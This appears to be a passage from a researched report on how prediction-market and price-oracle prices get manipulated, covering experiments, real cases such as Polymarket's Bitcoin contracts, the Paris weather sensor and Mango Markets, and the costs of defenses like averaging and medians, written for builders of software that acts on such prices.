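The researchers couldn't assign these features at random, so a busy market may recover faster for some other reason, such as more news about the event. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the push remained after a week.

### Small stakes and small pushes

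Manifold's users had little to gain from correcting a price. If a market was accurately priced at 50% and moving it cost the full $2, a trader who reversed the change would have gained about ten cents on average, and could only have given the money to charity. Many of these false prices may have lasted because nobody thought they were worth correcting.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested part of this objection after Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, which users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one, less a 5% fee. From December 2024 to February 2025, they pushed 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points. They chose 4 points rather than 5 because their first paper was already circulating and a string of 5-point moves might have looked suspicious.

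The gap between the two groups started at 8 points and shrank, but the pushed-up markets stayed higher on average on each of the six days with complete data. Recovery seemed faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43% of the push in the dollar markets and 51% in the mana markets. The sample was too small to show whether dollars made any difference.

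The follow-up addresses the complaint about play money better than the complaint about small stakes. The average push cost $15.72, so reversing one in a market near 50% would have earned about 60 cents. The experiment provides little evidence about contracts where a correction would earn thousands of dollars.

Rasooly and Rozzi think a manipulated price change of the same size might last even longer in a very large market, because reversing it would take more money and other traders would be more likely to assume that someone making such an expensive trade was well informed. Nobody has tested this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it, since the busier markets recovered faster. Large markets usually have more people checking the price as well as more money in them.

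The pushes were also modest, which the researchers suspect helped them last. A move from 50% to 55% could be a reasonable reaction to news, but a jump to 90% invites other traders to ask what happened. The researchers therefore expect very large pushes to fade sooner, though they didn't vary the size enough to test this. They also note that a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the amounts, which might work better than their single push.

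If the unmanipulated price is already close to an automatic trigger, a manipulator may need only a modest push to set it off. A move plausible enough that other traders don't react would also pass a simple check for sudden jumps.

### Simulated whales

Experimenters can't easily afford to move prices in the largest markets, so Smart and colleagues studied rich traders in an agent-based simulation, in which each simulated trader has a budget and follows a set of rules. They put one rich trader, or whale, among 100 well-informed traders. The whale always valued the contract at 60 cents, while the contract's true value started at about 50 cents.

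The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. That share depends on how far the whale's valuation is from the truth. Under the wealth-weighted average described earlier, a whale with 40% of the money and a valuation that is off by 10 points causes an error of 4 points. A whale that traded as if the event were certain would cause the same error with only 8% of the money.

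When a whale held 30% of the money, the price recovered at about the same speed whether the other traders ignored the market price or gave it moderate weight. If they relied on it entirely, the price swung back and forth and took longer to settle.

A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them matter most, but not that real traders behave that way. In this model, every trader receives a new and, on average, correct reading of the truth at each step, which practically guarantees that the price will recover once the whale's influence fades. Traders in a market on a distant or obscure event don't receive such readings. The steps also don't correspond to hours or days, so a developer can't use the results to decide how long to wait before trusting a price.

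The simulated whale is also a poor model of a manipulator. It trades on a fixed, mistaken opinion, but it has no decision to influence and never times its trades to set off a trigger. Smart and colleagues leave out payoffs from outside the market and any effect of the price on the election.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in whether traders shared an idea of the right price. Horse races happen every day, and Rasooly and Rozzi think bettors at the track probably agreed on roughly what the odds should be. Iowa's traders had polls and a second market on the same vote. Most Manifold questions had no equivalent on Metaculus, and a trader who saw a price move might reasonably have wondered whether someone else knew more. Prices recovered faster on the questions that were also on Metaculus, which fits this explanation, although the evidence for it is weak.

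The other likely reason is how soon the outcome is known. A bettor who spots a false price at the track gets paid after the race, whereas someone who corrected a price on Manifold might have had to wait months to earn a few cents. The researchers had excluded every market due to close within 30 days.

Timing explains less of the pattern, though. The Iowa traders undid most pushes within hours even when the election was months away, and they took longer to undo those made near the election. Deck and colleagues' laboratory markets were over in minutes, and the manipulators still succeeded. The other traders in those markets had only weak clues and faced a well-funded manipulator who didn't mind losing money. No experiment has randomly varied how long traders must wait for the outcome, so we can only guess at the effect of timing alone.

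A false price on next month's interest-rate decision would probably not last long, because traders can compare it with surveys and futures prices, and the contract pays out within weeks. A contract on whether a small supplier will go bankrupt within two years is much more like the quiet Manifold markets, where most of the price change from a $2 trade remained a month later.

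## Trading records from real prediction markets

The stakes in real prediction markets are far higher than in a $2 push on Manifold, but trading records rarely show why someone traded. The most useful evidence comes from a few episodes in which the buyer's motive is known, and from a Bitcoin contract whose settlement rule changed partway through.

### Buying a price for show

In 1999 the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* published daily prices from a market on the city's state election. When the Free Democrats, a small party, were trading at 4.23%, their local headquarters emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts. In the email, which Andrew Hall quotes in *When Predictions Become News*, the party argued that the price had to rise before election day because many citizens mistook the market's figures for poll results. German parties generally need 5% of the vote to enter a state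 parliament, so a slightly higher price might have persuaded some supporters that their votes wouldn't be wasted. The email is clear evidence that the party intended to raise the price, but it doesn't show that the price won the party any votes.

Campaigns have more reason to try this now that large news organizations display the odds. CNN regularly shows Kalshi's prices, and the parent company of *The Wall Street Journal* has a similar arrangement with Polymarket. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors and voters treat those numbers as a sign of how a candidate is doing. Fortune (2026) describes how a candidate in the midterm elections could cite favorable odds to raise money or win endorsements, as candidates already do with polls.

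The motive for a suspicious trade is usually unexplained. On the morning of October 23, 2012, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney on Intrade, a prediction market that has since closed. Romney's price jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, which made the presidential race look almost tied. It then quickly fell back. Nobody has confirmed who the buyer was. It may have been a supporter hoping for better news coverage, but a careless trader in a hurry could have left the same record.

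In 2024, Donald Trump's lead on Polymarket was much larger than his lead in the polls, and some observers suspected that huge bets on him were an influence campaign. The buyer turned out to be a French investor who had commissioned private polls. Hall concludes that he was trying to make money, which seems right, because someone who only wanted to mislead the public would have little use for them. A program that rejected every price moved by one large buyer would also have discarded his information.

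### A fake poll

In August 2026, an unknown outfit called Median Strategies published invented polls on elections in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. The Los Angeles poll put the mayor, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared it. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) reported in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that Kalshi's price for Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post. About twenty Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts within minutes, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no visible effect on prices.

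According to The American Prospect, Polymarket's price for Bass was 61 cents the day before the poll and peaked at 70 cents on August 17, before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the fake. The rise took several days, so other news may have contributed to it.

The 21-year-old behind the polls called them a social experiment and denied betting on the races. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026) reports that Kalshi found no bets by him on those races, and that a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there. Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, so a search for his name couldn't show whether he had bet there.

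Kalshi described the episode as evidence that markets filter out misinformation, because the price on its own market barely moved. It also cited its own study of the Los Angeles primary, where a trader bet more than $1 million on candidate Spencer Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. That would be a much faster recovery than in any of the experiments where researchers deliberately moved prices.

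A fake poll is also cheaper than a large purchase, because its author doesn't have to lose money on trades. It can defeat the safeguard of checking market prices against polls circulating on social media. A program that did this would have found that both had moved toward Bass, and might have taken this as confirmation. Polling databases run by *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne were a better check, because their staff had left the poll out when Median failed to provide basic information about itself.

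### Thick markets, thin markets and liquidity floors

The cost of moving a price varies widely between markets on the same exchange. In *When Predictions Become News*, Hall examined Kalshi's order book for JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Moving the last trade from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little more than $30,000. Kalshi's market on the 2028 Ohio Senate race had a much wider spread and far fewer contracts on offer, and Hall judged that moving the price a lot there would be quite cheap.

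As in the port example, the average loss is much smaller than the cash needed. At 32 cents each, $30,000 buys about 94,000 contracts. If the right price is 30 cents, they are worth about $28,100, so even in the thick market the push would cost less than $2,000 on average.

Hall recommends that broadcasters adopt liquidity floors, reporting a price only if the market has enough standing orders. Software could use the same rule, for example by ignoring any price that somebody could move by three cents for less than $10,000. The Vance contract would pass this test, but the made-up port contract from earlier would fail because $65 is enough to raise its last trade to 70 cents. Hall also recommends that broadcasters show a time-weighted or volume-weighted price instead of the last trade, and that exchanges consider pausing trading after violent, unexplained price moves. He discloses consulting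 income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, though his proposals would keep some of Kalshi's prices off television.

The program has to check the floor every time it reads the price, because a market's depth can change a lot. Nechepurenko reports that the price impact of a given amount of trading in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market fell more than tenfold over ten months. Nechepurenko also says the market was most influential in the summer, when a small purchase could still move the price a long way.

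Traders can also cancel their orders right after the program checks the floor. Someone who wants a thin market to pass could post extra orders just before the check, although other traders might accept them before they are canceled. A floor also offers little protection against a fake poll that convinces many traders at once.

Any useful minimum for trading activity will exclude many of the markets that software users care about most. Presidential elections have plenty of other forecasts, but a small supplier's bankruptcy may have only one thinly traded market. A program that rejects that market's price will have to find another source or leave the probability blank.

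### The Signal Credibility Index

Nechepurenko proposes the Signal Credibility Index to predict which price moves will influence people such as donors, journalists and party leaders. It multiplies three quantities:

SCI = VR × (1 − TS) × (1 − HHI).

VR, the variance ratio, measures whether a price move tends to continue or reverse:

VR = variance of 30-minute price changes / (6 × variance of 5-minute price changes).

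It equals 1 if the price wanders at random. It is higher if the price keeps drifting in one direction, and lower if jumps tend to reverse. TS measures how evenly traders are buying and selling. If *B* is the volume of purchases and *S* the volume of sales, then

TS = 1 − |*B* − *S*| / (*B* + *S*),

so 1 − TS is close to 1 when almost everyone is trading in the same direction. HHI, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, measures concentration by adding up the squares of the traders' shares. It is 1 if one trader holds everything and 0.05 if twenty traders hold equal amounts.

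Nechepurenko applied the index to Trump's price on Polymarket after three events in 2024:

| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| June debate | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| July assassination attempt | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The scores look more precise than they are. Nechepurenko had no figures for concentration and assumed it was moderate in all three cases. He judged two-sided trading qualitatively, and the table gives the variance ratio only as above, below or about 1. The assassination attempt scores high mainly because the price change lasted, which is already visible in the table without an index. Nechepurenko doesn't test whether donors or journalists responded more strongly to the price moves with higher scores.

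The larger problem for software is that the index gives higher scores to one-sided trading, which Nechepurenko acknowledges can also be a sign of manipulation in a thin market. Suppose a manipulator buys steadily for several hours through twenty equal accounts, and purchases total $9,500 while sales total only $500. Then 1 − TS is 0.9. If the steady buying produces a variance ratio of 1.2, the index is 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.03, well above the score for the assassination attempt. If other traders recognize the false price and sell $6,000 of contracts instead of $500, the score falls to about 0.26, so a manipulated price scores highest when nobody trades against it.

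The index also treats all concentrated trading as less credible. The French investor's large bets would have lowered the score for Trump's price, even though he had paid for information that other traders lacked. The index may help predict which prices people will find persuasive, because a lasting, one-sided move probably impresses them. But a program that used it to decide whether a price was correct could accept some of the least accurate prices.

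### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin contract

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket opened trading in a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window begins every five minutes. Someone who owns the contract can try to make it pay out by trading Bitcoin itself just before the window closes. Dai and colleagues examined 16,073 of these contracts from the first eight weeks and found strong evidence that people were doing this.

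Polymarket settled the contracts using Chainlink, a price oracle that combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges. Traders who profit from gaps between exchanges keep those prices very close together, so pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange, can also move the combined price. The push doesn't have to be big, because Bitcoin's price changed by only 0.066% in the median five-minute window, or $66 if one bitcoin costs $100,000. In a quarter of windows it changed by less than 0.03%.

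Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading during these eight weeks with trading in the summer and early autumn of 2025, before Polymarket offered any of the short Bitcoin contracts in the study. They measured net order flow, the difference between the amounts that traders actively bought and sold. The typical size of net order flow rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, which is when a small push to Bitcoin's price is most likely to change the winner.

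In the ten seconds after each window closed, Bitcoin's price reversed about a tenth of its move from the previous ten seconds in most windows and about a quarter in closely contested ones. The 2025 data showed no such reversal. If the late buyers had been acting on news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they moved it.

To find the windows with the strongest pushes, the researchers divided net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same window. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. The measure doesn't use the contract's price or outcome. These windows occurred disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade Bitcoin and a given purchase moves its price more.

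Pushes against the favored side often succeeded. A side trading at 90 cents or more ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a large push went against it. For favorites trading between 80 and 90 cents, the figures were 9% and 54%.

Some of that difference would exist whatever the traders' motives were. The normal windows include many in which late trading helped the favorite, whereas the 34% comes only from windows in which a large order went against the favorite. An honest order of the same size could also have changed the winner. The comparison shows that late orders decided many payouts, but the argument that traders placed them for that purpose depends on the timing, the reversals and what happened when the settlement rule changed.

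### Who profited, and whether it was hedging

Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this standard. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, who earn money by continually offering to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

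Dai and colleagues inferred manipulation from these profits and did not observe anyone's intent. The Binance data don't identify traders either, so the study can't show that the owners of the winning wallets placed the Bitcoin orders. Luck probably also inflates the total, because the study chose wallets by their profits. Among 243,000 wallets, some would by chance do well in any set of 1,613 windows and break even in the rest.

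The estimate has changed a lot between versions of the paper. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reported about $1.28 million from an earlier version that also covered about 16,000 contracts over two months. The evidence of unusual trading is therefore much firmer than the $8.2 million estimate.

Market makers who have sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin's price rises may have an innocent reason to buy Bitcoin, which is to offset their risk. But there is almost nothing to hedge when a contract is trading at 97 cents with ten seconds left, because a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value. Yet the chance of losing rose from 1% to 34% in these contracts.

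Dai and colleagues also found that market makers built up their contract positions gradually, while the Bitcoin purchases came in a burst of about $1.7 million at the end. This difference in timing is evidence against hedging, but it is weaker evidence for contracts near 50 cents, whose value becomes extremely sensitive to Bitcoin's price in the last few seconds. Some market makers might reasonably wait until then to hedge. Hedging could therefore explain part of the late trading in those contracts, but it doesn't explain why near-certain results were overturned.

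### What happened when the settlement rule changed

The first version of the study appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On August 7, Polymarket stopped settling the contract on a single price and began using a 30-second average, which it extended to 60 seconds a week later. Pushing the price during just the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much as before.

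Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. The table also includes the original eight weeks. The late order flow row shows how much order flow in the last ten seconds increased over the 2025 level, relative to the rest of the window.

| | February–April | May–August | August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single price | Single price | 60-second average |
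| Increase in late order flow | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Favorites at 90 cents or more that lost after an opposing push | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same favorites in normal windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Under the average, the remaining late trading no longer moved Bitcoin's price more than in 2025 and was no longer concentrated in the close contests. The reversals after the close also disappeared.

The fall in order flow is the best evidence about motive. Somebody trading on news about Bitcoin has no reason to trade less on Binance because Polymarket changed how it settles a contract. A manipulator does, and so does a market maker who hedges, because settling on an average price makes the contract less sensitive to the last few seconds. The fall therefore links the late orders to the Polymarket contract, while the losses of near-certain favorites point to manipulation rather than hedging. The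 fall in successful pushes is weaker evidence about motive, because averaging reduces the effect of every late order.

The researchers also followed the 921 wallets that met their definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated windows before the change and $8,000 in such windows afterward. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because a group selected for past profits usually does worse later. Some manipulators may also have left because of the publicity, and about two thirds of the wallets had stopped trading the contract.

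The researchers found little sign that manipulators adapted by spreading their orders across the whole minute. Some trading moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in close contests, and no more money changed hands between traders in windows with heavy trading during that minute than in normal ones.

A longer contract also appears to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement source, but late order flow rose by only about 7% at settlement, and the researchers found no reversal. In their model, each order moves the price one step up or down, and a push can change the winner only if the price is still close to where it started. If the steps were random, like coin tosses, the ups and downs would cancel out completely in 50% of cases after two steps, 25% after ten and 8% after a hundred. Informed traders make this even rarer because they keep pushing the price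 toward the asset's true value.

### Warning signs that software could miss

A liquidity floor based only on Bitcoin market depth on Binance would have been easiest to meet when manipulation was most likely. Dealers there lose money when they trade with people who know something they don't. A manipulator's late order contains no news, so trading against it is safer than usual, and the model predicts that dealers will offer to trade more. In the close contests, depth on Binance was about 19% higher just before settlement than in other windows, while depth on Polymarket was about 64% lower.

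A calibration test over all the contracts might also have missed it. Large pushes went against favorites trading at 90 cents or more in only 304 windows, and those favorites lost about 104 times. Those losses amount to less than 1% of the 16,073 contracts, and most of the other prices could still be accurate.

Settlement manipulation also makes outcomes less reliable as training labels. The usual remedy for untrustworthy market prices is to train a model on outcomes instead, but some of the outcomes in these contracts were the result of manipulation. The training data would show that Bitcoin rose, even if somebody had pushed the price up for only a few seconds to win a bet.

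These results come from one contract on one asset, and other contracts that pay according to a financial price may be much harder to manipulate. Dai and colleagues note that Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 index run for at least a week and settle on prices from a closing auction, which combines many people's orders. By contrast, Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. A program that reads prices from such contracts would need the settlement rule as well as the current odds.

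### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Some prediction markets settle on readings from a single instrument. In spring 2026, Polymarket settled its Paris temperature contracts using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, and people bet up to €430,000 on some days, according to the Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*. The readings spiked on April 6 and April 15. Traders who had bet on unusually high temperatures won about $34,000, and one of them won $21,000 of that.

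The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. According to Newswav, it cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" and its analysis of the sensor data. This is good evidence that somebody interfered with the equipment, but it doesn't establish who did it or whether the winning traders were involved. The use of a hairdryer is the best-known detail but the least certain. Travel Extra's headline, *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*, attributes the claim to Météo-France, but Newswav describes it as unverified speculation.

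A brief spike was apparently enough to win, which suggests that the contracts depended on the day's highest reading. Heating a sensor by 4°C for 15 minutes can raise the day's high by as much as 4°C, but it raises the 24-hour average by only about 0.04°C. Using the median of several stations would be another defense, because a manipulator would then have to tamper with more than one.

On most days, a price based on the weather forecast would still have been a good estimate of the temperature in Paris. On those two days, software that checked the price against the official reading would have marked a good forecast as wrong, and anyone training a weather model on the station's uncorrected data would have included the same false readings.

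## Automated lenders and exchanges that acted on false prices

For years, programs on blockchains and cryptocurrency exchanges have lent money and seized collateral based on market prices. Their failures are precedents rather than direct evidence, because the programs use the prices of assets such as coins instead of the probabilities of events. But they follow the same kind of fixed rule as systems that act on market-implied probabilities, accepting a price and paying out before anyone checks whether it is right. Two differences affect how much damage a false price can do. An event contract can't trade above $1, which limits how far anyone can inflate its price, and it eventually settles, whereas no outcome ever shows what a coin was really worth.

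### Borrowing against a token

A program on a blockchain can't look up a price by itself, so a price oracle collects prices from one or more exchanges, combines them and puts the result where the program can read it. A lending program then works in three steps:

1. The borrower deposits tokens as collateral.
2. The program multiplies the number of tokens by the oracle's price and lends up to a set share of the result, say 50%, in another currency.
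3. If the price falls so far that the loan exceeds a set share of the collateral's value, the program lets others repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount. This is a liquidation.

The program doesn't check the borrower's name or income, so the collateral is its only protection.

Suppose a token trades only in a pool that holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000. The pool is an automated market maker with a simpler formula than Hanson's. It keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and its price is the dollars divided by the tokens, so the price starts at $1. At that price, someone who owns 20,000 tokens could borrow $10,000 against them. Instead, they pay another $10,000 into the pool and take out 5,000 tokens. The pool now holds $20,000 and 5,000 tokens, so the price is $4. The program values all 25,000 of the borrower's tokens at $100,000 and lends $50,000.

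The borrower never repays. Other traders sell tokens to the pool until the price is back at $1, which leaves the collateral worth $25,000. The borrower gave up $30,000 in tokens and cash to get $50,000. The lender loses at least $25,000, and probably much more, because selling the 25,000 tokens into such a small pool would raise only about $7,100.

On a blockchain, the whole sequence can sometimes run as a single transaction. *ACon²* (2022) points out that nobody else can then trade against the false price before the loan goes out.

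### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange and lender on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, trader Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $114 million from it, nearly everything it had available to lend. The most detailed public account is the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), which contains allegations rather than a court's findings.

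According to the complaint, Eisenberg put $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One account bet that MNGO, Mango's own token, would rise, and the other took the opposite side, on more than 400 million contracts at about 4 cents each. On October 11, he bought MNGO within half an hour on all three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. The token was thinly traded, and on one exchange about $75,000 was enough to raise its price from 4 cents to 45. It reached 13 cents on another and 91 cents on the third.

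The oracle averaged the three prices, and the contracts rose to 54 cents on Mango. The first account had gained about $200 million on paper. The second account owed that gain and held only $5 million, but Mango's program accepted the full value of the first account's position as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed the $114 million in other coins and moved it off the platform. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about 2 cents.

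The next day he offered to return part of the money if Mango would drop any criminal investigation and let him keep about $65 million as a reward for finding a flaw. He returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

Nothing in the software had broken. People really had traded MNGO at those prices, and the program lent what its rules allowed.

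A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. On wire fraud, he found no false statement, because Mango had no terms of service and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" button carried a promise to repay. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he also wrote that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". In that reasoning, the judge treated the inflated price as the collateral's real value, as Mango's program had.

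The ruling doesn't make the trades on the other three exchanges lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged those trades by their effect on the broader market, regardless of what Mango's code permitted.

Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a brief of December 22, 2025 that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans. The appeal appears unresolved. The civil suits by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were still pending in May 2025, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*, and their later status is unclear. In January 2026 a judge held Mango Labs to a settlement of nearly $700,000 with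 the SEC, according to Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026). When a company's software pays out based on a market price, the courts may not reverse the payment.

### Coins that lost their dollar value

A lending program can also lose money when nobody has manipulated the price. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) compares what happened to lenders when stablecoins, which are designed to stay at one dollar, fell below that price.

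In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC dropped to about 88 cents. The oracle at Aave, a large lending program, tracked the market price, so borrowers lost collateral at the depressed price. The liquidations left about $300,000 of debt without collateral. USDC was back near a dollar within days, but the liquidations had already happened.

In March 2026 the oracles for another stablecoin, USR, kept valuing it at a dollar after its market price had fallen. The fixed price prevented any borrower from being liquidated and gave people a reason to take out new loans. If a program lends 90 cents per coin and the coin sells for 70 cents, anyone can buy it, borrow against it and keep the 20-cent difference without manipulating any price. Depositors lost $8.55 million.

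The timing of the loans supports this explanation. Borrowers took out the USR loans after the coin's price had fallen below the amount they could borrow against it. The same was true of 95% of the loans against a third coin, msUSD. The price of a fourth coin, USDO++, fell only 0.66% below the amount people could borrow against it, which was less than the extra cost of buying the coin in bulk. All but $3,000 of the USDO++ loans have been repaid or still have enough collateral behind them.

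The two loss figures don't prove that following the market is safer, because the episodes differed in size and the $300,000 leaves out what Aave's borrowers lost. *When the Peg Breaks* concludes that each oracle rule protects one side of the loan and exposes the other to losses.

### The liquidations of October 10, 2025

On October 10, 2025, the American government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Many traders were betting with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close such bets once the collateral no longer covers the losses. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of these bets over the next 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Each forced sale pushed prices lower and could trigger the next one, the same kind of feedback loop as with the credit rule.

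*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value, while Bitcoin and two other large coins fell by roughly 10% to 20%. When losing traders' collateral runs out, an exchange can close winning traders' positions too, so that it doesn't owe them money it can't collect. The exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day. Several other exchanges did the same after their insurance funds ran out, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025).

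So far, the programs were reacting to a real fall in prices. But Binance also let customers back their bets with another stablecoin, USDe, which it valued at the price on its own exchange. That price dropped to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere.

A customer with 10,000 USDe and a debt of $8,000 has $2,000 to spare when the exchange values each coin at a dollar. If the exchange values the coins at 65 cents, they are worth $6,500, less than the debt, so the exchange sells them and the customer is left with nothing. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation.

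Whether the false collateral prices helped cause the crash is disputed. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls it "the record collateral-depeg cascade", which implies that the collateral was central. Binance said the market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC and that the coins lost their value only after 21:36. Other evidence fits that order. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to 20:50, and Hyperliquid's forced closures fell between 21:16 and 21:21. If Binance's times are right, its collateral rule made the losses worse but didn't start the crash.

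Some traders suspected that somebody had attacked the collateral rule on purpose, but nobody has proved it. Outsiders can't easily check, because Binance no longer provides its public files of individual liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classes the October 10 crash as an outside shock, but it bases that label on how prices behaved beforehand. It gives the opposite label to an April 2025 crash that also followed tariff news. On present evidence, the false prices on October 10 seem to have come from a bad valuation rule during a panic, unlike the false price at Mango, which somebody planned.

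### Organizations that let a market decide

MetaDAO, an organization on Solana, uses decision markets to choose which proposals to carry out. These markets are closer to prediction markets than lending programs are, although the prices are still those of a token. According to Neodyme's *Security Peer Review*, a proposer opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in MetaDAO's token, META. Trades count only if they are in the market that matches the decision. If the proposal succeeds, a program carries it out and makes any payment it includes.

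For a proposal to pass, the token's price in the pass market may have to exceed its price in the fail market by a minimum margin. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut an organization's rewards by 70%, with a threshold of 3%. If the token trades at $1.00 in the fail market, it would have to trade at about $1.03 in the pass market.

In at least one documented attempt to buy a decision, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META from MetaDAO at below the market price. He put $250,000 into influencing the markets so that the proposal would pass, much of it into buying META in the pass market. Other traders sold to him and the proposal failed, according to the founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, which presents the episode as proof that such markets resist manipulation.

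The episode doesn't prove that much. Hawkins may not have lost much of the $250,000, because the proposal's failure canceled his trades in the pass market. He would have overpaid for META only if the proposal had passed. The traders who stopped him also earned nothing from those canceled trades. They may have wanted to protect the META they already owned, and an organization with fewer attentive owners might not have stopped him.

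A proposer may not need to buy anything to distort the prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that proposers can make the pass price exceed the fail price without creating value for the token's owners. For example, a developer could threaten to abandon a project unless a proposal to pay them passes. The fail price would drop, and the proposal would look good by comparison. The essay concludes that these systems currently need human reviewers to screen proposals, which means everyone has to trust the reviewers.

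### What the defenses cost

The most common defense is a time-weighted average price. The oracle keeps a running total of past prices. To calculate the average, the program subtracts the total at the start of the window from the total at the end and divides by the time between them. In the $4 example, a one-minute push would raise a 30-minute average only to $1.10. The borrower could get only $13,750 for tokens and cash worth $30,000.

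*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) simulated a price manipulation attack on ether. Selling 50 ether into a pool cut ether's price there by 56%, to $888.89, while the average price stayed close to the original. *Defending the Peg* (2026) got a similar result by averaging and combining several sources. Both simulations used brief attacks, which averaging handles best.

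Evidence from outside simulations is less reassuring. *ACon²* attributes losses at the lender Inverse Finance to a short averaging window. It adds that a manipulator can make even a long window cheaper to beat by colluding with miners, who decide which transactions go into the blockchain. *Ormer* (2024) also reports that recent research found these averages less resistant to manipulation than expected. A manipulator who can hold the false price for the whole window may not pay much for it. At an average of $4, every 5,000 tokens bought for $10,000 support another $10,000 of borrowing, which covers the purchase.

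A longer averaging window would have helped Mango a great deal. Half an hour at 54 cents would have raised a 24-hour average from 4 cents to only about 5. But an average is just as slow to reflect real price changes. If a token falls from $1 to 70 cents and a program lends 80% of its 30-minute average price, anyone can borrow more against the token than it costs for the first twelve minutes. The lender can prevent this by lending a smaller share of the average, and *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) notes that averaged prices usually require stricter loan limits.

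The delay from averaging is worse for event contracts, because their prices often jump in response to real news. If a court ruling moves a contract from 60 to 99 cents, a 24-hour average will still be about 80 cents twelve hours later. Polymarket could stop most late price pushes on its Bitcoin contract with a 60-second average, but only because traders had been making them in the last ten seconds.

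Some oracles also stop reporting when the current price strays too far from the average. This protects against sudden price manipulation, but in a real crash it leaves the lender unable to liquidate anyone, as happened with USR.

Taking the median price across several exchanges protects a program when only one price is false. If Eisenberg had pushed MNGO up to 91 cents on only the third exchange, the average of the three prices would have been 33 cents and the median 4 cents. He pushed up all three, so the median would have been 45 cents, still eleven times the unmanipulated price. A median of outside prices would probably have helped Binance's customers more, since USDe was cheap mainly on Binance. But it would have shifted the risk to Binance, which might have had to sell the coins in its own market for 65 cents. The median also lags when news moves the price on one exchange first, and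 many event contracts trade on only one or two exchanges, too few for a median to exclude a false price.

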